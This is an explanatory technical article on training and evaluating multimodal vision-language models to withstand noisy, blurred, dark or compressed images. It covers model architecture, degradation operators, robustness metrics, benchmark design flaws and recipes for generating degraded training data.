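# Training multimodal models to withstand degraded images

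## How a multimodal model reads an image and what degradation does to it

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read signs, charts, receipts and road scenes, but the pictures they supply are often noisy, blurred, dark, heavily compressed or badly framed, which makes the models less accurate. Researchers call such an unintended loss of image quality a degradation, or a corruption. Most experiments on training models to withstand degradation use open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their conclusions may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

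### From pixels to an answer

In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026), a model receives a photograph of a road junction and the question "What is the color of the traffic light?" The light is red, but the model answers green. Most models use three networks to get from a photograph to an answer.

The image encoder first cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of its surroundings. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that appears in many robustness experiments, uses an encoder named CLIP and gets 576 vectors from a 24-by-24 grid of patches. A distant traffic light may fill one or two patches. The projector, or connector, then converts the vectors into image tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. Some projectors also merge neighbouring patches. InternVL3.5-8B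 goes from 1,024 patches to 256 tokens, and Mistral Small 3.1 passes on only 81, according to Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. Finally, the language model processes the image tokens and the question in a few dozen successive layers and outputs the answer piece by piece. A few recent models have no encoder. Gemma 4 12B, for example, sends 280 lightly processed image tokens straight into the language model.

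In most current models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the image tokens come before the question, so their content cannot depend on the question. The model encodes the whole junction without any signal that the traffic light matters.

Bhutani and colleagues measured where in the language model the answer stops depending on the image tokens. They collected questions that a model answered correctly on a clean photograph and wrongly on a degraded copy, then reran the degraded copy, replacing its image tokens at one chosen layer with those from the clean run. Depending on the model, this recovered 92 to 100 percent of the answers at the earliest layer they tested and 0 to 2 percent at the last. The effect fell by half around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. As the question's tokens absorb information from the image, replacing the image tokens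 helps less. The damage is also concentrated in a small number of tokens. In the four encoders they examined, restoring the 12 to 23 most influential tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them, and matching that with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many.

### Two stages of training

The encoder usually learns by contrastive pretraining, the method behind CLIP. A training batch holds N images and their N captions. The image encoder produces a vector vᵢ for each image, a separate text encoder produces a vector tⱼ for each caption, and training raises the similarity of true pairs relative to all the false ones. With sᵢⱼ as the scaled similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

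−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption. The loss is small when the junction photograph lies closer to "cars waiting at a red light" than to the other captions in the batch. Nothing in it rewards detail that captions leave out, and nothing asks for the same vector when the photograph is blurred.

Instruction tuning comes later and trains the encoder, the projector and an already capable language model on images paired with questions or requests and the desired answers. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, computed one word piece at a time. At this stage the model learns to answer "what color" with "red" instead of a caption. But many recipes freeze the encoder and update only the projector and the language model, which then have to work around any weakness the encoder has on poor images.

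### Kinds of degradation

Noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Large shapes survive because the eye or a network can average over many pixels, but contrasts smaller than the noise are lost. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail such as edges, small print and texture. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks, breaks each into coarse and fine patterns, and rounds away the fine ones. At low quality settings it also leaves visible edges between blocks. Darkness squeezes the picture into a few brightness values, and in a real camera it makes sensor noise larger relative to the signal. Fog makes distant objects look grey and faint, while rain and snow cover parts of the scene with streaks and flakes.

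Bad framing can crop or rotate an image. A crop deletes part of the scene but leaves the remaining pixels undamaged. A rotation deletes little, but it shows objects at angles that are rare in training images. Few robustness tests include either one. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) is an exception, and it also cuts images away step by step from each of the four sides.

Researchers usually produce these effects with software, at three or five levels of severity. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 types of degradation at three severities to six standard question-answering benchmarks. Its starting model, the open 7-billion-parameter Bagel, averaged 66.9 on the original images and 59.6 at the highest severity. Motion blur lowered the score most, to 56.4, followed by darkness at 57.6 and lens blur at 57.8. The score was 59.8 with noise and 61.2 with JPEG compression. This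 ranking is only a guide, because it depends on how strong the experimenters made each effect.

Adversarial changes differ from these kinds of damage because an attacker chooses them to fool a particular model. Using knowledge of the model, the attacker searches for the pixel change δ that makes its error as large as possible while moving every pixel by no more than a small bound ε. The result often looks unaltered to a person, whereas a blurred photograph looks bad to everyone. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the encoders that best resisted attacks also lost less performance to ordinary corruption. They were compared with other attack-resistant encoders, however, so this is weak evidence that training against attacks is a good way to prepare for blur.

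### The size of the loss

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest recent measurements, added twelve kinds of corruption to driving and daily-life video clips and tested 23 open models with the same questions on the clean and corrupted versions. Every model lost accuracy, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Larger models did not reliably lose less. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy fell by 10.4 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 11.3 at 2 billion and 7.9 at 27 billion.

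Commercial models from the past year vary much more widely. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports their accuracy on spatial and physical reasoning questions under increasing noise. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) covers a harder setting, in which the model must work out from images how to operate an appliance.

| Model | Degradation | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Source |
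|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | strongest noise | 64.1 | 64.0 | *Geometric Parrots* |
| Claude Opus 5 | strongest noise | 62.4 | 56.2 | *Geometric Parrots* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | strongest noise | 50.8 | 49.8 | *Geometric Parrots* |
| Gemini-3-Flash | heavy JPEG compression | 55.0 | 51.1 | *Household Devices* |
| Gemini-3-Flash | strong blur | 55.0 | 38.5 | *Household Devices* |

The 16-point fall under blur makes sense because operating an appliance depends on icons, small labels and the outlines of buttons. The same contrast appears on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that mild noise left GLM-5.3 within 2 points of its clean score, while *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that strong zoom blur lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 12.3 points. The models and severities differ, so the gap does not isolate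 the effect of blur, but it does show that robustness to noise is a poor guide to robustness against other damage.

The newest models with a usable measurement are GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, shrank images in six steps, down to 1/32 of their original width and height, and tested text reading, chart reading, attribute recognition and the search for small objects. At full size, the two commercial models scored about 20 points above the average of 27 open models, but this lead disappeared as the images shrank. The comparison is flawed because images below a model's minimum input size counted as wrong answers, and both commercial models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Still, strong and weak models should score similarly once the pixels no longer contain the answer, and an image at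 the smallest size keeps only about one pixel in a thousand.

### Lost and unused information

Some errors on a degraded image happen because the evidence for the answer is gone. Others happen although the evidence is still there, because the model fails to use it. For training the difference is decisive. Let Y be the correct answer, X the degraded image and f any network that processes it. By the data-processing inequality of information theory,

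I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I(A; B) measures how much B reveals about A. No encoder, restoration model or language model can get more about the scene out of a degraded image than the image still holds. What a trained network can add is general knowledge of what scenes usually look like, and that gives a likely answer in place of an observed one.

If noise hides the hue of a traffic light but the top lamp is still visibly the brightest, a model that has learned to use lamp position can recover the answer "red". If a bad crop cuts the light out of the frame, waiting cars suggest that it is probably red, but the image no longer shows it. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models described scientific figures. Blurring elements that a model could infer from the rest of the figure lowered description quality by 1 to 3 points, while blurring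 elements that it could not infer lowered the top models' scores by roughly 8 to 10 points.

Bhutani and colleagues supply the most direct evidence of how much of the damage is recoverable. They took the noise errors that clean image tokens could repair and ran the same noisy images through Restormer, a restoration model that estimates the clean image from the noisy one alone. On the restored images, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 56.5 percent of the questions it had missed, and Qwen2-VL 70.1 percent. Restormer had no access to the clean photographs, so for most of these errors the noisy pixels, together with general knowledge of what photographs look like, were enough. The samples are small (the first figure is 26 of 46 images), the questions are multiple-choice, and the noise is synthetic. The remaining errors may reflect lost evidence or the limits of Restormer, and the experiment does not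 distinguish between these causes.

Even on undegraded images, when a multimodal model answers wrongly, its image tokens often contain the evidence for the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues examined wrong answers about the color, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs. They passed each image token through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary, and checked whether, for example, "red" ranked above the other colors in the region of a red object. A small classifier then used the rankings from all layers to determine whether the evidence was present. It was present in 84.4 percent of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 percent of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. The share is probably lower on degraded photographs, because the encoder may fail to register the color at all. That failure can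 be repaired only if the evidence is in the pixels and the encoder discards it.

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, uses the term prior bias for a plausible answer that does not depend on the actual image. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models often gave the same answer through seven increasing levels of blur, even after object outlines had become indistinguishable, instead of reporting that the image was unreadable. A model that scores better on degraded images after training may therefore see better or just guess better, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

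### Where training can intervene

Developers can address degradation as early as contrastive pretraining by including degraded images in the training pairs. This requires training an encoder on a very large collection of images. It takes less compute to start with an already trained encoder and train it to give a degraded image the same vectors that it gives the clean original. Developers can also replace the encoder with a more robust one or run several encoders side by side. All of these methods aim to keep image information that the encoder would otherwise discard.

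Instruction tuning on degraded images trains the projector and the language model, where encoded evidence goes unused, and it can be combined with extra training signals about the image's content. Another approach is to restore the image before the model interprets it. This can be done by a separate restoration model or by a unified model, which generates images as well as answering questions about them. Hao and colleagues, for example, train a unified model to restore the image and then answer. Real low-quality photographs can replace synthetically degraded images in most of these methods, but they rarely come with a clean version, so they can't be used where the clean image is the training target.

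## Measuring a robustness gain and its cost on clean images

Extra training can improve a model's answers on every kind of image, including clean ones, so a higher score on degraded images does not necessarily mean the model has become more robust. Hao and colleagues, for example, raised Bagel's score at the highest severity by 5.39 points, to 64.96. The clean score also rose, by 3.41 points, to 70.27, so the loss from degradation shrank by only 1.98 points.

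### What to fix before training

Separating the two effects requires a matched baseline, which is a second copy of the starting model trained in the same way on the same extra questions, but with clean images. Any difference between the two copies then comes from the degraded images. Hao and colleagues compare their model with Bagel before the extra training and with versions that lack one component, but not with a copy trained on clean versions of their 48,000 examples. They attribute the gain on clean images to the structured reasoning format that their models learned. A matched baseline would have shown how much of the gain on degraded images has the same cause.

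Both models need paired scores, from the same questions asked about the clean and the degraded version of each image. The degraded pixels should also be identical for both models, because different random noise patterns can favor one of them. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses a deterministic test protocol, which prevents this.

Asking both models the same questions also makes small gains easier to detect. In an invented example, training fixes 20 answers on a 300-question test and breaks 11. The score rises by 3 points, with a standard error of about √(20 + 11)/300, or 1.9 points. If each model had answered a different set of 300 questions, the standard error would be about 3.4 points at scores near 77 percent. Even with the same questions, the rise is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence of a gain.

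A model's score also depends on the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and other chance events in training. Training with several seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Hao and colleagues' tables give one figure per configuration. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 5.39 points, but the scores for the reward settings they compare differ by about 0.4 points, which could easily be noise.

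Finally, a single average is too coarse, especially for a developer who needs one particular ability. Their trained model lost 0.88 points at the lowest severity and 5.30 at the highest. At the highest severity, it lost 9.22 points on MM-Vet, whose open-ended questions each require several skills, but only 0.38 on RealWorldQA, which asks about the layout of everyday and driving scenes.

### Drop, relative robustness and corruption error

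Two simple measures compare a model with itself. If S is the score,

drop = S(clean) − S(degraded)

relative robustness = S(degraded) / S(clean)

The figures for these three models are invented:

| Model | Clean | Degraded | Drop | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0.875 |
| B | 84 | 74 | 10 | 0.881 |
| C | 78 | 74 | 4 | 0.949 |

B is better than A on both clean and degraded images, but has the same drop in performance between them. C has the smallest drop and the highest relative robustness, but B is still the better model because it does as well on degraded images and better on clean ones.

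The same thing happens with real models. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of adapting a small vision-language model to new tasks. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, updating every parameter gave a clean accuracy of 66.75 percent and a relative robustness of 84.86 percent at the highest severity. Training only an adapter, a small added network, gave 65.35 and 85.76 percent. The adapter had higher relative robustness, but multiplying the two figures for each method gives degraded accuracies of about 56.6 percent for the full update and 56.0 percent for the adapter. The adapter was therefore slightly less accurate on both clean and degraded inputs.

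A weak model can look robust because its score has little room to fall. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, tested a range of models on corrupted images. On a reduced version of that test, MiniGPT-4, an early open model, went from 27.7 percent on clean images to 28.3 on corrupted ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 79.7 to 73.2, but still scored far higher than MiniGPT-4 on the corrupted images.

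*ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating multimodal models, deals with this by counting only accuracy above random guessing. With four options, chance is 25 percent, so model A keeps 45 of its 55 points above chance, or 82 percent instead of 87.5. Chance may still be too low a baseline, because models can answer some questions without the image. When Chen and colleagues replaced every test image with a plain white one, the adapted models kept more than half of their clean score on three question-based datasets. Such questions reduce any measured loss. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* that the many questions that barely discriminate between models mask real differences in robustness.

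Image classifiers have an older measure, which remains useful for testing image encoders. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced it with ImageNet-C, a test of object recognition under 15 types of corruption. Let E(f, s, t) be the share of images that classifier f gets wrong for type t at severity s. Some types are harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

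CE(f, t) = Σₛ E(f, s, t) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, t)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet gets 100 by construction, and lower is better. The later classifier ResNet-50 gets 76.7. Part of that improvement is general, since its clean error is 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. Relative mCE removes this part by subtracting the clean error first:

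relative CE(f, t) = Σₛ [E(f, s, t) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, t) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

By this measure, robustness declined from AlexNet to the ResNet models, even though ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on every corruption type. Like the drop, relative mCE can mislead when read without the clean score.

### When a clean cost is worth paying

Model C gives up 2 clean points against model A and gains 4 degraded ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model will meet degraded images. Let p be their share. A's expected score is 80(1 − p) + 70p, and C's is 78(1 − p) + 74p, so C wins when 4p > 2(1 − p), which means when more than a third of the images are degraded. For any clean cost c and degraded gain g, the intervention pays off when

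p·g > (1 − p)·c, or p > c / (c + g).

If accuracy on clean images doesn't drop, any gain on degraded images is worthwhile. If an error on a degraded image does w times as much harm as one on a clean image, the threshold share of degraded images falls to c / (c + w·g). With w = 3, C beats A when more than one image in seven is degraded.

Chen and colleagues scored image captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people. Updating every parameter gave a score of 115.03 on clean images and about 78.7 at the highest severity, as calculated from its relative robustness. A method that trains only 2.7 percent as many parameters had the best relative robustness, with scores of 113.06 and about 79.1. It loses 1.97 points on clean images and gains only 0.37 on degraded ones, so it raises the average score only if more than 84 percent of the images are badly degraded. Because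 the gain is so small, a slight error in measuring it could change this threshold considerably. A true gain of 1 point would lower it to 66 percent.

The rule assumes the test resembles actual use. Developers often quote the gain at the highest severity, where it tends to be largest, but most poor photographs may be only mildly degraded. If C's gain over A shrank to 1 point on mild blur, C would be the better choice only if more than two thirds of the images were degraded. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but benchmarks usually weight all types equally because those frequencies are unknown.

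### The benchmarks

The four tests that recur in this field include *R-Bench*, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built around the path a picture takes from the scene to the model; MMD-Bench, which Hao and colleagues made to test their own method; and MLLM-IC, from Qiu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Material | Types | Severities | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | object recognition | 15 | 5 | error rate |
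| R-Bench | multiple choice, open questions, captions | 33 | 3 | accuracy; a language model for open answers |
| MMD-Bench | six existing benchmarks | 16 | 3 | each benchmark's own |
| MLLM-IC | questions on 34 capabilities | 40 | 5 | accuracy |

ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of the ImageNet validation images, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Its creators, Hendrycks and Dietterich, ask researchers not to train on these images. But in *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 750,000 ImageNet-C image pairs to teach Bagel to restore pictures, so ImageNet-C could no longer test their model on unseen degradations.

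R-Bench has 495 questions for each of its three tasks. Many of its degradations are software effects, but for problems in the scene or the camera, such as darkness or a shaking lens, Li and colleagues changed the physical conditions and retook the picture. Most models did worst on these scene and camera problems. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 0.58 on scene problems and 0.57 on camera problems, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 on problems from later steps such as compression and transmission.

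R-Bench reports two scores. Absolute robustness is the score on the degraded image. Relative robustness, which differs from the ratio defined above, multiplies the score of the clean answer by the agreement between the clean and degraded answers. On multiple-choice questions, this is the share that a model answers correctly on both the clean and the degraded image. At the lowest strength, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on absolute robustness and 0.75 on relative robustness, which implies that it answered about 7 percent of the questions correctly only when the image was degraded, presumably sometimes by luck. Agreement alone would be a poor score, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice would get full marks. Li and colleagues raise this objection to *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024), which measures the self-consistency of a model's outputs.

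Some R-Bench scores rise as the corruption gets stronger. ShareGPT4V, an open model, went from 0.61 to 0.65 on open questions between the middle and highest strengths. Li and colleagues suggest that certain corruptions may help a model extract features. A simpler explanation is that each strength was tested on different questions, since the multiple-choice scores are consistent with the 495 questions being split into three groups, one per strength. Comparisons between strengths are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models at the same strength.

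In MMD-Bench, every test image appears in 48 degraded versions, so all severities share the same questions. Its overall score is the unweighted mean of six benchmarks of very different sizes. MM-Vet has 218 questions and MMBench has 2,974, so one MM-Vet question affects the mean almost 14 times as much as one MMBench question. Hao and colleagues took their training degradations from the same 16 types that MMD-Bench uses, so it does not test their model on held-out degradations. They also tested the model on the degraded half of R-Bench, a benchmark they did not design.

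Of the four, MLLM-IC gives the most detailed results by task. Between the mildest and the strongest blur, DeepSeek-VL lost 25 percent of its score on recognizing objects and their parts, compared with 17 percent on spatial perception. A reduced set of 50 questions per capability, 8.4 percent of the full set, preserves the overall trend and cuts that model's test time from 75 hours to 6.3, which makes it practical to run the test with several seeds.

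The highest severity also differs between benchmarks. In R-Bench it is strong enough to mislead people, in MLLM-IC's open-ended settings people can still recognize the image, and in MMD-Bench many fine details are beyond recovery. A 5-point gain at "high" severity on one benchmark is therefore not comparable with the same gain on another. Baselines can differ even on the same test. For untrained Bagel on R-Bench's degraded images, Hao and colleagues report 61.64 out of 100, and Tang and colleagues report 0.577 out of 1 (57.7 out of 100). This gap of almost 4 points is as large as many published gains, so developers of a new method need to rerun the baseline with their own scoring.

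### Answer style in judge-scored captions

Captions can't simply be marked right or wrong like multiple-choice answers, so R-Bench uses a language model to compare each caption with a reference text and rate how complete, accurate and relevant it is. For captions of about 40 words, this judge checks how well each point in the reference is matched. If the reference mentions a red light, two waiting cars and a wet road, a model that has learned to write "cars at a junction" covers fewer of these points than a model that lists everything in view, even if both encode the image equally well. Li and colleagues have the judge score each answer five times and average the results, which reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent bias toward fuller answers.

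Their human volunteers' scores depended heavily on the task format. On degraded images, the volunteers answered 91 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 0.425 on captions, barely above GPT-4o's 0.414. Since they could see the images well enough to answer the questions, they probably scored low on captions because they mentioned different things from the reference.

Training can change this style. At the lowest strength, Tang and colleagues' method raised Bagel's caption score from 0.47 to 0.83, but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 0.72 to 0.74. Across all strengths, the overall score rose from 0.577 to 0.740, and captions account for about 71 percent of that gain. The other two tasks gained 0.07 on average. Part of the training used worked chains of reasoning, which probably also taught the model what a full answer looks like. Using those examples without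 restoration training raised the overall score to 0.620.

Better perception probably also contributes. With restoration switched off, the fully trained model scored 0.56 on degraded images, slightly below untrained Bagel, although switching it off may also disrupt the model's learned answer format. Tang and colleagues also examine whether their scores depend on the choice of judge, but a different judge may also give higher scores to more complete captions. A more direct check is to score captions of the clean images from both the method and a matched baseline. If the method leads by the same margin on clean and degraded images, its lead probably comes from style or general skill, and the gain in robustness is close to zero.

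## Choosing and generating the degraded training images

To train a model to answer questions about degraded images, developers need degraded images with known answers. Real low-quality photographs rarely come with known answers, so developers usually take clean images that already have questions and answers and degrade them with software.

### Operators and severity

Let x be the value of one color channel at one pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Gaussian noise gives

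x′ = x + σε,

where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength. The software then clips x′ to the range from 0 to 1. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at a sensor:

x′ = Poisson(λx) / λ,

where Poisson(m) is a random count with mean m. A smaller λ means fewer particles and more noise. The standard deviation is √(x/λ), so noise is larger in bright areas but hides more detail in dark ones, where the signal is weaker still.

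Blur is a convolution,

x′(i, j) = Σ k(a, b) · x(i − a, j − b),

with weights k, called the kernel, that add up to 1. A bell-shaped kernel gives Gaussian blur, a flat disc imitates a lens out of focus, and a line imitates a moving camera.

In JPEG compression, each block has 8 by 8 pixels and 64 patterns, and the software rounds the weight F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Q:

F′ = Q · round(F / Q).

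The quality setting scales all the steps. In the common implementation, the steps at quality 20 are 2.5 times those at quality 50. If the step is 40 at quality 50, a weight of 30 rounds to 40. At quality 20 the step is 100, so the weight rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears.

Darkening multiplies every value by a factor f below 1. By itself this destroys little, although f = 0.1 squeezes the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file into 26. Haze also needs to know how far away things are. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model*, generate it with

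x′ = x·t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to the object, β the density of the haze and A the brightness of the light it scatters.

Severity is the choice of these parameters. The settings in *VLM-RobustBench* are typical:

| Operation | Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | λ | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Lens blur | disc radius, pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 |
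| Motion blur | kernel length, pixels | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| JPEG | quality | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Darkening | f | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

"Low" and "high" settings are not comparable across types of degradation. By the formula above, shot noise at its low setting has a standard deviation of 0.14 on a mid-grey pixel, more than Gaussian noise at its high setting. Damage that looks severe to a person also doesn't always hurt a model much. Across nine models on MMBench, the strongest darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. In the Qwen3-VL family, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered scores by 0.3 points, and the strongest upsampling, a resizing artefact, lowered them by 28.7.

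A developer who samples every type and level of degradation equally spends much of the training on images that the model already handles. It makes more sense to measure the starting model's drop in performance for each setting and sample more from those with a large drop, as long as the images still contain the answers.

### One corruption per image or a chain

The simplest method follows ImageNet-C and gives each image one type of corruption at one severity. Images with the same type and severity can still differ, since Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a new fog cloud for every foggy image. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy and blurred images have slight compression too. Hao and colleagues use this method for their training data, drawing one of 16 types and one of three levels for each image. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, 2026) uses 12 types at five levels.

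The other recipe follows an image through its life and can damage it several times. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-R1*, built a generator with essentially the same 16 operations as Hao and colleagues, arranged in four stages:

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | lens blur, lens flare, motion blur, dirty lens, saturation |
| Transmission | compression, block change, shifting, scan lines |
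| Environment | darkness, atmospheric turbulence, noise, color diffusion |
| Post-processing | sharpness change, graffiti, watermark damage |

For each clean image, the generator picks several types of degradation at random and gives each a strength s between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Tang and colleagues applied the generator to 11,000 examples from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that call for general knowledge, and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

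Suppose the generator receives the photograph of the road junction and draws strengths of 0.4 for lens blur, 0.5 for compression, 0.7 for darkness and 0.6 for noise. For illustration, assume a linear scale from 0, which means no change, to 1, which is the "high" setting in the table of parameters. The distant red lamp appears as a disc with a radius of one pixel. Its red value is 0.9 and the surrounding housing's is 0.3, a contrast of 0.6.

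1. Lens blur uses a disc with a radius of 2 pixels. The disc has four times the area of the lamp, so the contrast at the lamp's center falls to 0.15.
2. Compression runs at quality 60. It changes the lamp only slightly, because the blur has already removed most of the fine detail.
3. Darkness multiplies every value by 0.37, which leaves a contrast of about 0.056.
4. Noise adds random values with a standard deviation of 0.06.

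Each step alone would have left the lamp easy to see, but together they make its contrast slightly smaller than the noise on any single pixel. The blurred lamp covers more than a dozen pixels, though, so a network that averages over them can probably still find a reddish spot.

The generator also records the types and strengths of the degradations. GPT-4o uses this record and the correct answer to write the reasoning that *Robust-R1* uses to train its model.

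Neither recipe has a clear advantage in the published results. The two teams trained different models on different questions, and Tang and colleagues used both kinds of data in *Robust-U1*, starting with ImageNet-C and using the *Robust-R1* images in the later stages. Chaining degradations covers more combinations but leaves fewer examples of each. Hao and colleagues use one corruption per image, so their 24,886 supervised training examples include about 520 for each of 48 settings. If a chain took exactly one operation from each of the four stages, there would be 240 combinations even before counting strengths, and 10,000 images would give about 42 examples of each. A developer can also mix the two. Hugging Face's *OD-CLIP* page offers a dataset with separate single-degradation and mixed-degradation parts.

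Software-generated corruption only approximates real damage. Tang and colleagues take the fall in image quality as corruption strength rises as evidence that their data mirror real conditions. That is a weak test, since any working blur or noise function would pass it. Qiu and colleagues made a more informative comparison using FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two image sets. Real corrupted images were 15.9 from synthetic ones and 22.9 from uncorrupted ones. They conclude that the synthetic versions are faithful, but the first distance is more than two-thirds of the second.

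### The order of operations

Applying the same four operations in a different order gives a different image. If noise is added before darkening in the junction example, the darkening reduces the noise along with the lamp's contrast, so the contrast is 2.5 times the noise on a single pixel instead of 0.9 times. The order of compression and noise also matters, because JPEG rounds away part of any noise already in the image but does not affect noise added later.

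When a phone photographs a dark scene, the sensor adds noise before the phone compresses the file. The seven steps in Li and colleagues' R-Bench follow this physical order: environment, camera, digital conversion, encoding, transmission, decoding and enhancement. *Robust-R1* puts the environment third, after transmission, so its dark and noisy images can have fresh grain on top of compression blocks, which cameras seldom produce. Neither team measured how much the order affects accuracy, but the physical order takes no extra work to implement, so it is the better default. Some real images are degraded a second time, such as a screenshot that is compressed again when someone sends it, and a generator can include a few of those.

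### How many clean images, and how strong the damage

If degraded images make up a share q of the training examples, the average training loss is

(1 − q)·L(clean) + q·L(degraded).

With p and w again standing for the share of degraded images in use and the relative harm of an error on one of them, training weights the two kinds of error as their harm would if

q = wp / (1 − p + wp).

One degraded image in five and w = 3 give q = 0.43. This is only a starting point, because the initial model has already learned from many clean images and may need fewer of them to keep its clean accuracy.

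Experiments do not give a single best share of training images to degrade. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) trained small image classifiers partly on computer-generated pictures and repainted some of these in the styles of artworks. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, accuracy and robustness peaked when 40 to 50 percent of the generated pictures were repainted. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, classifiers trained only on generated pictures were most robust when all of the pictures were repainted. Repainting is not the same as blur or noise, and classifiers are not multimodal models, but these results are a reason to try several shares. *Robust-R1* degrades every training image, some of them barely, and its model did not lose accuracy on clean images, perhaps because its image encoder stayed frozen.

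If an image gets several degradations and each strength is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the training data will contain few mildly degraded images, even though these may be the most common kind in use. The strongest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw and 0.8 for four. With four degradations, only one image in 16 has all its strengths below 0.5. Squaring each draw raises that share to one in four.

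A curriculum changes the mix of clean and degraded images during training. Going from clean to noisy lets the model learn the task on clear images before it practices on degraded ones, but the last updates, on the hardest images, may reduce its accuracy on clean ones. Going from noisy to clean protects clean accuracy but may let the model forget how to handle degraded images. Researchers have tried the clean-to-noisy order mainly on self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without captions. Developers who tune a finished multimodal model on degraded images already roughly follow that order, because its earlier training used mostly ordinary pictures. For them, keeping some clean images in every batch is a simpler way to protect clean accuracy than a schedule.

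### When the answer is no longer in the picture

All these recipes reuse the clean image's answer for the degraded image. Rusak and colleagues state the underlying assumption that common corruptions do not change what an image means, so a model should not change its decision. That holds for a little noise but fails when the blur is so strong that nobody could tell whether a traffic light is red.

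The training loss for such an example is still −log P("red"). Since the image gives no evidence, the model can lower this loss only by learning which answers are common for the question. If 60 percent of the traffic lights in the training set are red, the best it can do is give "red" a probability of 0.6, and it will then answer "red" every time. It will be right 60 percent of the time on a test with the same mix of lights, which looks like robustness. It has also learned to state a color without expressing doubt. A large model may instead memorize the answers over repeated passes through the data.

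In *Robust-R1*, tuning the starting model on degraded images without the written reasoning lowered its multiple-choice score at R-Bench's highest degradation strength from 0.573 to 0.476. Invalid labels may help explain the drop, but the caption scores fell too, so other causes are possible.

The simplest remedy is to cap the severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image representations, leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth level because the target object is often no longer visible. R-Bench's middle level, just below the one that misleads people, seems a natural cap. At that level a person notices the damage but still understands the picture, so most labels stay valid. But a cap applies equally to every question, even though a blur that hides a license plate leaves "Is it day or night?" easy to answer. It also discards images that a person could still read with effort, which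 are valuable for training.

Filtering each image together with its question avoids this. Human judges are slow and expensive. Lan and colleagues had experts look at about 10 percent of their 110,000 generated images and reject those that looked unnatural, such as dense haze indoors. That review checks whether the damage is plausible, but it doesn't check whether a given question can still be answered from the image.

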